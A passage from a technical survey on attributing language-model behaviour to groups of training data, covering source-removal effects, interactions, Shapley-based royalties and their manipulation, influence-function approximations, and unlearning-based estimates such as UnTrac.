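Magnusson and colleagues describe choosing between pretraining datasets as one of the most consequential decisions in developing a model. Data suppliers also think in terms of collections. According to *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025), suppliers who seek compensation want to know the relative importance of their data within the full training set. A regulator writing a rule about unlicensed books needs to know the effect of removing all such books.

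A quality filter scores each page separately and discards the low-scoring ones, but the developer decides whether to use the filter and where to set its threshold. The effect of that decision is the effect of removing all the rejected pages together. *DataDecide* tests this with several corpora that keep only the top 10 or 20 per cent of pages according to a classifier.

Requests about single documents are a better counterexample. Someone may ask a developer to delete one page about them, or an author may sue over one book. But in many such cases the decision doesn't depend on the model's performance, because a page can violate someone's privacy whether or not deleting it lowers a benchmark score.

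A measured effect can also be a poor guide to the next training decision, even when the right source was measured. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by how useful it is for pretraining decisions, but warns that the examples that have influenced a model most so far aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next. The warning applies equally to whole sources, because a model may have learned a great deal from a source and have little left to learn from it.

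### When one document is the right unit

*LMD3* (2024) points out that much of the work on single documents assumes a behaviour traces back to a small set of training examples. That is unlikely for a broad skill such as reading comprehension but plausible for a rare fact or a memorized passage.

A single document's effect is easier to measure when f is narrow. Suppose a model has memorized a paragraph that appears in only one document, and its loss on that paragraph is 0.1 when trained with the document and 2.6 without it (invented figures). Even if the loss has a standard deviation of 0.3 between runs, the effect is about six times the standard error of the difference between two runs. The same reasoning applies to a minor painter's birthplace if only one page mentions it. Removing the whole website would also make the model forget the birthplace, but it wouldn't show which page the model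 learned it from.

A small set of documents can also affect a model's safety. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 ordinary conversations and found that models trained on the mixture behaved unsafely more often than models trained on the ordinary conversations alone. Removing the entire dataset would reveal that it contained a problem, but a developer who wants to keep the ordinary conversations has to find the unsafe examples.

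## Redundant and complementary sources

Two sources interact when the effect of removing both differs from the sum of their separate removal effects. The difference is the interaction:

interaction(A, B) = f(D without A and B) − f(D without A) − f(D without B) + f(D).

Let f be 1 if the model has a particular fact or skill and 0 if it doesn't. In the redundant example, newspapers A and B both reported the year a bridge opened, and no other source did. In the complementary example, A publishes documents in Welsh, B publishes the same documents in English, and a model learns to translate only if it trains on both.

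| | Redundant: the year | Complementary: translation |
|---|---|---|
| f with A and B | 1 | 1 |
| f with only A, or only B | 1 | 0 |
| f with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of removing A | 0 | −1 |
| Effect of removing B | 0 | −1 |
| Effect of removing both | −1 | −1 |
| Interaction | −1 | +1 |

The newspapers' separate effects sum to zero, although removing both leaves the model unable to give the year. The separate effects of the Welsh and English documents sum to −2, twice the effect of removing both, because removing either set alone eliminates the whole skill. If f is a loss rather than a performance score, the interactions have the opposite signs.

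Most real sources fall between these extremes. In the study of injected thoughts described earlier, preference training on all eight domains together raised the detection score by 25.9 points, while the gains from training on each domain alone add up to 164.4. The domains were therefore highly redundant, perhaps because almost any preference data provides most of the benefit. Norwegian experiments, covered in the section on opted-out and unlicensed sources, also found that combined gains were smaller than the sum of the separate ones.

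Measuring an interaction takes four arms instead of two. Each arm also needs twice as many runs because the result combines four noisy averages, so the total is four times the number of runs needed to measure a removal effect of the same size. Influence functions can give a second-order estimate with less compute, as the next section explains. Testing pairs may not be enough. If three newspapers reported the year, removing any two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero. The model loses the fact only when all three are removed.

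### One publisher or all of them

A publisher considering blocking crawlers alone needs to know the effect of removing only its site, while a trade association planning a joint withdrawal needs to know the effect of removing all its members' sites. A near-zero effect for one publisher is weak evidence about the effect for the whole association.

The distinction matters in court, where Meta has defended itself against copyright claims by arguing that individual books are worth almost nothing as training data. According to a *Vanity Fair* article quoted in a blog post by nickmvincent, Meta's expert witness estimated that one book affected performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06 per cent, "a meaningless change no different from noise". In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed that a model's performance depends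 on the amount and quality of its training data. According to the Authors Guild, the court also noted that "books make for especially valuable training data".

Both claims can be true. One book's effect may be near zero because the book is a tiny part of the corpus, but small effects can still add up. If 100,000 books each contribute 0.0001 points, they contribute 10 points together. One book's effect may also be near zero because other books contain the same material, and then the joint effect can be far larger than the sum of the separate effects. Meta's figure doesn't help to estimate the joint effect in either case. Even if effects did add up, a limit of 0.06 per cent per book would allow a combined effect of up to 60 per cent for 1,000 books.

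Redundancy also weakens suppliers who negotiate separately. If ten newspapers carry the same facts, nine can withdraw without affecting the model, which loses those facts only when the tenth withdraws. A developer that pays each newspaper according to its leave-one-out effect therefore pays all ten nothing. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models*, support collective bargaining by the people who create data and note that blanket licences could meet some financial goals without fine-grained attribution.

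### An average over coalitions

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a way to divide a joint gain among the members of a group. For training data, the members are sources, and a coalition T is any subset of them. Let v(T) be the benefit of training on the sources in T, compared with training on none of them. With n sources, the Shapley value of source i is

φᵢ = Σ [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × [v(T with i) − v(T)],

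where the sum runs over every coalition T that doesn't contain i. Equivalently, add the sources one at a time in random order, record how much v rises when source i joins, and average that rise over all possible orders.

In the redundant example, A adds 1 if it comes before B and 0 if it comes after, so each newspaper gets one half. This avoids the leave-one-out result, in which both get zero. But the Welsh and English publishers also get one half each, since whichever comes second adds the whole skill. The Shapley value divides credit among sources, and a value of one half doesn't show whether the model would lose the whole skill or none of it if a publisher withdrew.

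The rule has a strong mathematical justification. It is the only one that satisfies four conditions:

- The shares sum to the total benefit.
- Sources that contribute equally to every coalition get equal shares.
- A source that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- If two measures of benefit are added together, so are the shares.

Computing exact Shapley values requires a training run for every subset of the sources. For n sources that is 2ⁿ runs, or 256 for eight sources and about a million for twenty, before any repeats to reduce noise. For image generators, *SurrogateSHAP* (2026) replaces these runs with an approximation that takes less compute.

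The average itself is also open to objection, because Newspaper A's half comes entirely from comparing a corpus that contains A alone with one that contains neither newspaper. A developer who already has B will never face that choice. Almost any data looks useful when a model has little else to train on, and *AME* (2026), which extends Shapley payments to suppliers of base models and fine-tuning as well as data, warns that small coalitions can give weak contributors undeserved credit.

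### Royalties for copyright owners

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose using Shapley values to pay copyright owners for each output. They define the value v(T) of a set of owners T as the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities of generating that output, that of a model trained on data from the owners in T and that of a baseline model trained without any of the owners' data. An owner's royalty share is its Shapley value divided by the sum of all the owners' Shapley values, with negative values counted as zero.

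They tested this with small groups of owners to keep the number of combinations low. For art, the owners were Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso and Rembrandt, so there were 16 combinations. An artist's share was highest when the image closely resembled that artist's work, and prompting for a blend of several styles spread the shares among those artists. For text, they trained a 410-million-parameter language model on general web pages and then fine-tuned it on combinations of five datasets. When the output was a medical abstract, a dataset of such abstracts had the highest Shapley value, and a collection of full medical papers also scored highly. Wikipedia had a small positive value, and the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative one.

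These results are plausible, but a method that only measured resemblance could have produced much the same rankings. The image experiments also don't test full removal, because they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which had already trained on a huge collection of web images that almost certainly included paintings by all four artists.

Another test used four brands as owners and asked for logos of Coca-Cola and DHL, which weren't among them. The shares were nearly equal, which Wang and colleagues regard as a good sign because no owner received a disproportionate amount. However, the formula always divides the full royalty, even if nobody contributed much, so Sprite and Google would each earn about a quarter of the royalty on a Coca-Cola logo. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that turning Shapley values into ratios undermines one of the four conditions, that shares sum to the total benefit.

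They expect the scheme to work best with a few owners, since small owners' shares would be tiny and noisy. They leave open how to treat owners who can't or won't negotiate, and how to stop owners from splitting or copying their data to earn more.

### Two accounts instead of one

Suppose newspaper A opens a second account and submits its report on the bridge through both. Three accounts now supply the year, and each gets one third of the credit. A's total share rises from one half to two thirds, and B's falls to one third, although the duplicate adds no new information. With k accounts, A would get k/(k + 1). *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) proves more generally that if a source never adds more to a larger coalition than to a smaller one, duplicating its data under a second identity never reduces its total Shapley payment and can increase it.

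A buyer might catch exact copies, but a seller can also earn more by splitting its data between accounts without copying any of it. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows this for complementary sources. If A divides its Welsh documents between two accounts, and the model needs both halves as well as B's English versions, then all three accounts are essential. Each gets one third, so A again collects two thirds. This example proves that no payment rule can both follow the Shapley value of the registered accounts exactly and always prevent gains from splitting.

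They also simulated a data market with eight suppliers and a simple classifier. A supplier that split its data among three accounts multiplied its total Shapley payment by 1.60, or by 1.74 if it also duplicated data. To prevent this, they grouped similar examples into clusters, kept one representative of each set of copies, and computed Shapley values for the clusters. This reduced the factor for copying from 1.74 to 0.96, so the supplier received slightly less than it would have without cheating.

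Clustering failed against suppliers who split their data across accounts without copying it, because nothing in the examples linked the accounts. The factor stayed at 1.61, and a looser similarity threshold raised it to 1.84 by merging the data of unrelated suppliers. Only knowing who owned each account brought it down to 1, so a market needs to check suppliers' identities as well as their data.

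The Banzhaf value gives equal weight to every coalition and removes the incentive in these small examples. Each of the three accounts gets one quarter, so A's total stays at one half. But the payments sum to only three quarters of the benefit, and scaling them up to distribute the rest gives A two thirds again.

*Faithful Group Shapley Value* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of splitting a "shell company attack" and demonstrates it on Wang and colleagues' logo experiment, in which four brands each supplied 30 images. When Google and Sprite each split their images into groups of 20 and 10, both brands' shares rose above Vodafone's for the prompt "A logo by Vodafone".

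Their solution is to compute a Shapley value for each item and pay each owner the sum. Moving items between accounts then doesn't change the total payment. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies their versions of Shapley's conditions and also keeps an owner's payment independent of how other owners group their data.

However, this solution is less fair. If A published nine articles with the year of the bridge and B published one, A gets nine tenths of the credit, whereas a source-level Shapley value would give each newspaper half. Sources can also still gain by copying, and Lee and colleagues describe preventing this in general as an open problem. The number of training runs their fast algorithm needs grows slightly faster than the number of items, so it is practical for 120 logos but not for a web corpus.

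### Fees, royalties and bargaining

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask in *What's a Credit Worth?* whether attribution is accurate enough to set royalties. In their model, a music platform can pay each artist a fixed fee, a royalty based on estimated contribution, or a mixture. Noisy estimates make royalties unpredictable, so artists who dislike risk need extra pay to accept them. A platform that only maximises profit always chooses the fixed fee. Royalties make sense only if someone, such as a regulator, also values a close link between payment and contribution.

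To measure the noise, they fine-tuned an audio generator on 22 artists' catalogues and retrained it 22 times, leaving out a different catalogue each time. They compared the measured effects with estimates from two attribution methods. At most one artist's estimates were precise enough to justify royalties. The two methods ranked contributions about equally well, but their scores differed in scale by a factor of about 1,000, which matters when scores determine payments. In a second test, with 100 artists and a model that writes melodies and harmonies, no artist's estimates were precise enough.

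The case for fixed fees is convincing for these methods, but the measured effects are an imperfect standard. Zhang and colleagues trained only one model for each omitted catalogue, so some of the disagreement may come from run-to-run noise. Leave-one-out effects also miss redundancy. Two artists with interchangeable styles would each appear to contribute nothing, so royalties based on even a perfect estimate of these effects would pay them nothing.

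When artists are redundant, losing several together does more harm than the sum of the harms from losing each one separately. Zhang and colleagues also argue that distinctive artists follow this pattern, because nobody can replace their styles. But if two styles are irreplaceable and valuable mainly in combination, losing both does less harm than the sum, as in the translation example.

Actual deals don't depend on either kind of calculation. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists prices such as $5,000 per book from HarperCollins, $60 million a year from Google to Reddit, and more than $250 million over five years from OpenAI to News Corp. Of 24 major deals, only seven pay the people who created the data. Through their union, *Le Monde*'s journalists won a 25 per cent share of revenue. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also point out that a dataset's value depends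 on what the buyer already has, so a second archive of the same news may be worth little to a developer who has the first.

Whether suppliers gain from bargaining together depends on how their data interact. Wang and colleagues suggest including the developer as a participant in the Shapley calculation and giving any coalition without the developer a value of zero. For sources A and B, this gives the combined shares below, and the developer gets the rest.

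| | A and B bargain separately | A and B bargain as one |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Complementary | 2/3 | 1/2 |

Redundant suppliers gain by uniting because the developer can no longer use one in place of the other. Complementary suppliers lose by uniting because each could already block the whole benefit alone. Including the developer also means that A no longer gains by submitting its bridge report through a second account. A's two accounts would get one twelfth each, the same total as before, while B's share would fall from one sixth to one twelfth and the developer's would rise from two thirds to three quarters.

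## Estimating group effects with influence functions

Measuring removal effects by retraining takes at least one training run per group, and usually several. An influence function estimates the effects of many groups from a single trained model. It computes how the model would change if a group's weight in training were reduced slightly, then extrapolates linearly to a weight of zero.

### A sum of single-example scores

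Suppose the corpus has N examples and training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimize their average loss. The estimate takes three steps.

The first is to reweight the group by multiplying the loss of every example in S by 1 − t and leaving the other examples alone. Setting t = 0 gives the full corpus, and t = 1 removes the group. Let θ(t) be the parameters that minimize the reweighted loss.

The second step replaces the path of θ(t) with a straight line. At a minimum, the loss has zero slope in every direction. Since θ(t) is a minimum for every t, the slopes have to stay at zero as t rises, and this condition determines how fast the parameters move. Write gᵢ for the gradient of example i's loss at θ̂, which lists its slope for each parameter. Write H for the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average loss curves. At t = 0, the parameters move at the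 rate (1/N) H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ, where the sum runs over the group. Keeping to that rate until t = 1 gives

θ(1) − θ̂ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ Σ gᵢ.

The third step treats the measure f as a straight line too, by multiplying the parameter shift by the gradient of f:

f(θ(1)) − f(θ̂) ≈ Σ (1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Each term in the sum is the estimated leave-one-out effect of one example, so the group's estimate is the sum of its members' scores. The product ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ is the same for every example, so one difficult calculation and one multiplication per example are enough to score any group. Self-loss is an exception, as Koh and colleagues point out, because f then depends on the group being studied.

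### Removing part of an average

The size of the error is easy to see in a model that learns only the mean of N numbers. The model is a single number θ, and training minimizes the average of ½(xᵢ − θ)². The best θ is the overall mean, m. Let S be a fraction a of the numbers, with mean m_S. The remaining numbers have the mean (m − a·m_S)/(1 − a), so removing S shifts the model by

a(m − m_S)/(1 − a).

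In the influence formula, each gradient is m − xᵢ and the Hessian is 1, so the estimate is a(m − m_S). It is always 1 − a times the true shift. If the overall mean is 10 and the group's mean is 13, the figures are:

| Share removed | True shift | Estimate | Estimate as a share of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.0303 | −0.03 | 99% |
| 10% | −0.33 | −0.30 | 90% |
| 25% | −1.00 | −0.75 | 75% |
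| 40% | −2.00 | −1.20 | 60% |

The estimate is too small because it uses only the mean's initial rate of change. As the group loses weight, the total weight shrinks, so each equal reduction moves the mean more than the last.

The error reverses when a developer adds data. Adding 40 per cent more numbers produces an estimate 1.4 times the true shift. Koh and colleagues expect the same reversal for groups in general, so a first-order estimate will tend to overstate the effect of an archive that a developer is considering licensing.

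Estimates can be far from the true effects and still rank groups correctly. If every group makes up 40 per cent of the data, every estimate is 60 per cent of the true effect, so the ranking is correct. When groups differ in size, the estimates can rank them in the wrong order. Suppose group A is 10 per cent of the numbers, with a mean 5 below the overall mean, and group B is 40 per cent, with a mean 1.2 below. The estimated shifts are 0.50 for A and 0.48 for B, but the true shifts are 0.56 and 0.80.

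### Good rankings and poor magnitudes

Koh and colleagues tested the estimates on the 1,700 groups per dataset described earlier. The five datasets covered hospital readmissions, spam, object recognition, handwritten digits and relations between chemicals and diseases. The researchers tried to make the estimates fail by choosing groups whose members would act together. They built groups in seven ways:

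- examples with similar values of one feature
- clusters of examples with similar features
- clusters with similar gradients
- random examples from one class
- random examples from any class
- examples with large positive influence on a test example's loss
- examples with large negative influence on it

Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 between the estimated and actual effects across the datasets and measures, even though the errors in size were often large. The estimates were usually too small, except for groups with negative influence on the test loss. The correlation was also high for groups that weren't built for the experiment, at 1 for the automatic labelling rules and between 0.77 and 0.86 for crowdworkers.

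To find out where the errors come from, Koh and colleagues used a more accurate estimate called a Newton step, which replaces H with the curvature of the loss on the remaining data. The Newton step is exact for the mean and for any linear model with a squared loss. In their logistic regressions it came close to retraining, with more error on the hospital data. Most of the first-order error therefore came from using the old curvature. The Newton step takes much more computation because each group needs its own inverse matrix.

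When the group consists of copies of one example, the two estimates have a simple relation:

Newton estimate = first-order estimate / (1 − c).

Here c is the copies' share of the curvature in the direction of that example. For the mean, c equals a, the group's share of the data. In a model with many parameters, c can be large even when the group is small. If a source supplies 0.1 per cent of a corpus but c is 0.9, because almost nothing else in the corpus resembles it, the first-order estimate is a tenth of the Newton estimate. The first-order estimate may therefore most severely understate the effects of the sources that are hardest to replace.

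Differences in c between groups can also ruin the ranking. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the estimates had little correlation with the Newton results, even though each group contained only copies of one example. With more varied groups, the estimate and the Newton result could have opposite signs. Stronger regularization, a penalty on large parameters, limits c and improves both accuracy and ranking. But the regularization in their main experiments was too weak to explain the high correlations. They leave open why the correlations were so high on real datasets and whether the same would hold for neural networks.

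### Second-order corrections

*On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020) improves the estimate of how the parameters move in two ways. First, it raises the weight of the other examples as the group's weight falls, so that the total weight stays constant. This multiplies the first-order estimate by 1/(1 − a), which is enough to make it exact for the mean. Second, it adds a term for any difference between the group's curvature and that of the whole corpus. This term is zero for the mean, since every number has the same curvature.

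Raising the weight of the other examples corresponds to the rule of scaling up the rest of the mixture. Without regularization, the loss on the reweighted data has the same minimum as the loss on the smaller corpus, so influence functions of this kind can't distinguish scaling up from shrinking the run. The two differed in the earlier example with books because language-model training stops long before it reaches a minimum. An influence estimate can still account for a named replacement if the experimenter subtracts the replacement group's score, scaled to the same number of examples.

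Basu and colleagues tested their method on logistic regression, using artificial data and handwritten digits, with groups containing up to 60 per cent of the data. On the digits, when each group's examples came from one class, the second-order estimates' correlation with the measured effects was at least 15 per cent higher than that of the first-order estimates. For random groups, the gain was slight when the groups were small and almost always more than 40 per cent when they exceeded 36 per cent of the data. At a given group size, the factor 1/(1 − a) is constant and can't affect a correlation, so these gains must come from the curvature term.

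The second-order correction helped only marginally for a neural network. For a network with two hidden layers trained on the same digits, both estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining. Since this was a small network on an easy task, there is strong reason to doubt these estimates for larger networks, although the result doesn't show how much of the failure came from run-to-run noise in the retrained models.

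*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* leaves the parameter estimate alone and corrects the third step of the derivation, in which f became a straight line. Write uᵢ for H⁻¹gᵢ, u_S for the sum of uᵢ over the group, and H_f for the Hessian of f. The estimate becomes

(1/N) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ u_S + (1/2N²) u_Sᵀ H_f u_S.

The second term is a sum over pairs of examples, and each pair contributes uᵢᵀ H_f uⱼ. If f is a loss that curves upwards, this contribution is positive when removing either example would move the model in a similar direction. For a group of k near-duplicates, the first term grows in proportion to k and the second to k². Removing many helpful copies therefore raises the loss more than their separate scores suggest, and removing many harmful copies lowers it less. In logistic regression, similar examples with the same label are redundant, while similar examples with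 different labels are complementary, because together they indicate where the boundary should be.

The same formula estimates the interaction between two sources, A and B, as (1/N²) u_Aᵀ H_f u_B. When f is a loss, a positive value means the sources are redundant. With one vector per source, an analyst can estimate every pairwise interaction without the four retraining arms that each pair would otherwise need.

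A model that predicts the mean of its training numbers shows what this correction leaves out. Suppose the overall mean is 10 and f is the loss on a held-out number, 12. Removing a group that makes up 40 per cent of the numbers and has a mean of 13 lowers the model's prediction from 10 to 8, so f rises by 6. The table gives the estimates with and without each correction.

| | f as a straight line | f with its curvature |
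|---|---|---|
| Estimated parameter shift (−1.2) | 2.40 | 3.12 |
| True parameter shift (−2) | 4.00 | 6.00 |

The interaction term raises the estimate from 2.40 to 3.12. This is still about half the true effect, because the parameter shift is wrong. If the 40 per cent consists of two equal groups, the estimated interaction between them is 0.36, against a true value of 2.44. The estimate correctly indicates that the groups are redundant but greatly understates how redundant they are.

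Even so, the correction helped in six tests against retraining. The tests used logistic regression and a small network on handwritten digits, a small network on clothing images, a larger image network on CIFAR-10 photographs, and small networks on two regression datasets, one about concrete and one about Parkinson's disease. For each test, the researchers built 50 groups of similar examples, usually 400 per group, and retrained from scratch without each group. First-order estimates had a strong rank correlation with the retraining results on the digits but almost none on the harder datasets. Adding the interaction term gave the highest correlation in all six tests, with gains of up to 0.67.

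Also adding Basu and colleagues' parameter correction made almost no difference in some tests and made the results substantially worse in others. The mean needs both corrections, but the paper argues that for a neural network, the path of θ(t) may not be smooth enough for a second-order expansion. The groups within each test were also the same size, so these correlations don't show whether the method can rank a large source against a small one.

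A further experiment used the scores to choose data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. For each of seven tasks, each method selected 13,534 examples from about 270,000 examples of instructions and responses. Choosing the examples with the highest first-order scores gave an average result of 57.3, below the 63.0 from random choice. Using the interaction term to avoid redundant examples raised the average to 66.9. Both influence methods used the same gradients and training procedure, so this is good evidence that adding up separate scores can select a poor group even when the scores contain useful information.

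### Opposing effects within a group

A sum of scores also hides differences between the group's members. A newspaper could have an estimated effect near zero because its articles all have little effect, or because its court reports lower a loss and its puzzles raise it. *Groups Don't Move as One* (Choi, Heo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the usual group estimate is the centre of a cloud of points, one for each member's estimated effect on the parameters. Its measure of the spread in members' effects on f is half the variance of the members' scores, apart from a scaling factor. In three image classifiers, groups with more spread tended to have larger estimation errors.

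They then split each group into two clusters and weighted each cluster's contribution separately, choosing the weights with an approximation that includes the curvature of the removed examples. They scored the predictions with R², which penalizes errors in size as well as order. For logistic regression with 30 per cent of the data removed, the median R² was 0.891 with one weight for the whole group and 0.945 with two clusters. For an image network with 1 per cent removed, it rose from 0.965 to 0.975.

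These figures measure how well Choi and colleagues' predictions match a local response, not retraining. The local response starts from the trained model and reduces the group's influence while penalizing changes to the model's parameters and its outputs on the training data. For the mean, this gives almost the same answer as retraining because there is only one minimum, but a network retrained from scratch can reach a quite different one. Choi and colleagues chose the local response because earlier work had found that practical influence estimates for neural networks match it better than they match retraining. High scores show that a method predicts small adjustments to an existing model well, but they are weak evidence about a model that never trained on the group. The groups were also random samples, not sources or domains.

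### Scoring regions of a web corpus

The Hessian of a model with seven billion parameters has 49 billion billion entries, so nobody can compute or invert it directly. Analysts use a simpler matrix that ignores curvature between layers, and compress each gradient into a much shorter vector. They can then score documents one at a time and combine the scores by topic, format or source.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, did this for OLMo3-7B, a language model with a public training corpus called Dolma3. They found the scores of single documents too noisy to show which parts of the corpus support which abilities, so they combined the scores into 576 bins, one for each pairing of 24 topics with 24 formats. According to the project's companion page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), they scored 5,678,621 of about 1.26 billion documents, at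 most 10,000 from each bin. If the errors in document scores are independent, averaging 10,000 scores makes the error 100 times smaller. Averaging does not reduce errors that all the documents in a bin share, such as those from the first-order approximation.

The whole project took about 37,000 hours on H200 chips or their equivalent. Training a seven-billion-parameter model on six trillion tokens would take roughly 175,000 hours, assuming the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The map therefore took about a fifth as much compute as one full run. Measuring the bins by retraining would take 576 runs, even without repeats.

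The measures were four benchmarks: SocialIQA (reasoning about social situations), ARC-Challenge (science questions), and the social science and STEM parts of MMLU (general knowledge). SocialIQA's pattern of scores across the bins had a correlation of at most 0.21 with the patterns for the other three benchmarks, while those three patterns had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. The bins that most supported SocialIQA contained customer support, question-and-answer pages, literature and writing about social life. Documentation and academic writing most supported the other benchmarks.

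The map shows the average influence of a document in each bin, not the estimated effect of removing the bin. To estimate that effect, an analyst would have to multiply the average by the bin's document count in the full corpus, so a small bin with a high average could matter less than a huge one with a modest average. The map also standardizes the scores within each benchmark. If this includes the usual subtraction of the average, a negative score means that a bin supports the benchmark less than average, not necessarily that it does harm. The formula's derivation evaluates all gradients at the same parameters, but the map uses gradients from the base model for the training documents and from a version further trained to follow instructions for the benchmarks.

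Matlin and colleagues checked the scores with unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget chosen documents. For each topic, they compared making the base model forget the 200 documents with the highest influence scores with making it forget 1,000 random documents from the same topic, using three seeds for each condition. Forgetting the high-scoring documents reduced SocialIQA accuracy by a median of 1.6 points more than forgetting the random ones, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The amount of text can't explain it either, since the random sets had five times as many documents. On the other benchmarks, HCAI-Lab describes the effects as weaker, absent or reversed.

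Matlin and colleagues fairly call this "partial causal validation". Both conditions used documents from the same topic, so the check supports the ranking of documents within a topic but provides little evidence about the ranking of bins. It also tests a model that has learned from the documents and then partly forgotten them. High-scoring documents also had an advantage over random ones in two other models with public training data, Comma v0.1 7B-2T and DCLM-Baseline-7B, but the map of supportive bins differed between corpora. A developer therefore can't assume that the bins that support social reasoning in OLMo3-7B will do so in a model trained on different data. Removing whole bins and retraining, perhaps with a smaller model, would test the map directly.

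For such a test, an analyst can also compute the group scores directly. The gradient of a bin's total loss equals the sum of its documents' gradients, so one summed vector per bin gives the same first-order estimate as adding up millions of document scores, provided that the method doesn't rescale each document's gradient first. With 576 such vectors, the analyst can apply the interaction formula to all 165,600 pairs of bins. Without document scores, however, the analyst can't tell whether a bin's total combines large effects in opposite directions.

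## Estimating source effects by unlearning or removable modules

An influence function predicts how a trained model would change without changing it. An experimenter can instead alter the model, either by training it to forget a source or by building it from parts and removing one. Matlin and colleagues used forgetting to check their influence scores, but it can also be used to estimate source effects directly. The experimenter measures f on the altered model, so the estimate is only as good as that model's match to one retrained without the source.

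*Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) states this standard formally. Exact unlearning retrains on the remaining data, which gives A(D without S). Approximate unlearning starts from the trained model and aims to get close to A(D without S) without retraining. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) names privacy regulations as an early motive for this work. Someone who wants a model to forget a medical record mainly cares that the model can't reproduce it. But measuring a source's effect also requires every other ability to change by as much as it would after retraining.

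### Training in reverse

Many unlearning methods use gradient ascent, which adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the chosen source, instead of lowering it as training normally does.

The main difficulty with gradient ascent is knowing when to stop, as the model that predicts a mean shows. In the earlier example, retraining without a source whose mean is 13 lowers the prediction from 10 to 8. Gradient ascent also moves the prediction away from 13, but the steps get larger as the distance grows. With a step size of 0.01, the prediction is 8.02 after 51 steps, 4.89 after 100 and −8.95 after 200. An experimenter who hasn't retrained the model can't know to stop after 51 steps. In a model with many parameters, gradient ascent may never reach the retrained model at all.

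Isonuma and Titov's method, UnTrac, unlearns one training dataset by gradient ascent and estimates that dataset's effect as the loss on a test set after unlearning minus the loss before. This requires a separate unlearning run for every training dataset. A variant that takes less compute, UnTrac-Inv, unlearns the test set once and measures how much the loss rises on each training dataset.

To see why the two versions can agree, write g_S for the gradient of the loss on the source and g_T for the gradient of the loss on the test set. One step of gradient ascent on the source, with step size η, moves the parameters by η g_S. To first order, this changes the test loss by

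η g_Sᵀ g_T.

One step on the test set moves the parameters by η g_T and changes the source's loss by η g_Tᵀ g_S, which equals the change in test loss from one step on the source. The match is closest for a single step on a batch of all the examples. Over many steps, the two versions reach different parameters, where the gradients also differ. UnTrac-Inv should therefore work best with few steps and large batches, and Isonuma and Titov found this in practice. Its agreement with retraining improved for the first several passes and then declined with batches of 256 examples, but was poor throughout with batches of one.

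This derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but both UnTrac and UnTrac-Inv failed when Isonuma and Titov used such steps. On ToxiGen, the collection of toxic statements, their correlations with retraining were −0.15 for UnTrac and −0.10 for UnTrac-Inv. The correlations were 0.42 and 0.38 with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients. This rescaling depends on which dataset is being unlearned, so the two products no longer have to be equal. The derivation makes UnTrac-Inv a reasonable method to try, but comparisons with retraining are needed to show that it works.

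### Eight datasets and a small language model

Isonuma and Titov tested both methods on OPT-125M, which they trained on eight datasets: BookCorpus, CC-Stories, CCNewsV2, Project Gutenberg books, HackerNews, OpenWebText2, Pile-CC and Wikipedia. The datasets had 40,000 examples each in one setting and the unequal sizes described earlier in the other. They retrained the model without each dataset in turn, keeping the number of steps fixed, and compared the changes in loss with the estimates.

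The test sets were ToxiGen, WinoBias (sentences that pair occupations with gendered pronouns) and TruthfulQA (questions with false answers). A higher loss on these texts means the model is less likely to produce toxic, biased or false statements. The baselines included Arnoldi and LISSA, two ways of approximating an influence function. GradDot takes the dot product of the training and test gradients at the end of training, GradCos does the same but ignores the gradients' lengths, and TracIn adds up such products over several checkpoints. The table gives each method's correlation with the measured effects.

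| | ToxiGen, equal sizes | WinoBias, equal | TruthfulQA, equal | ToxiGen, unequal sizes | WinoBias, unequal | TruthfulQA, unequal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnTrac | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| UnTrac-Inv | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.59 | −0.19 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Influence function (Arnoldi) | −0.07 | 0.56 | 0.25 | −0.34 | 0.58 | −0.36 |
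| Influence function (LISSA) | −0.04 | 0.39 | −0.18 | 0.07 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| GradDot | −0.12 | 0.42 | 0.16 | −0.25 | 0.45 | −0.52 |
| GradCos | −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.45 | −0.34 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

The unlearning methods look best on ToxiGen, but Isonuma and Titov also used ToxiGen to choose their settings, such as the learning rate. The other two test sets give a fairer comparison. In their four columns, an unlearning method had the highest correlation in two, TracIn in one by a small margin, and the Arnoldi influence function in the other. The better argument for unlearning is that its correlations were positive in every column, while each baseline had at least one negative correlation.

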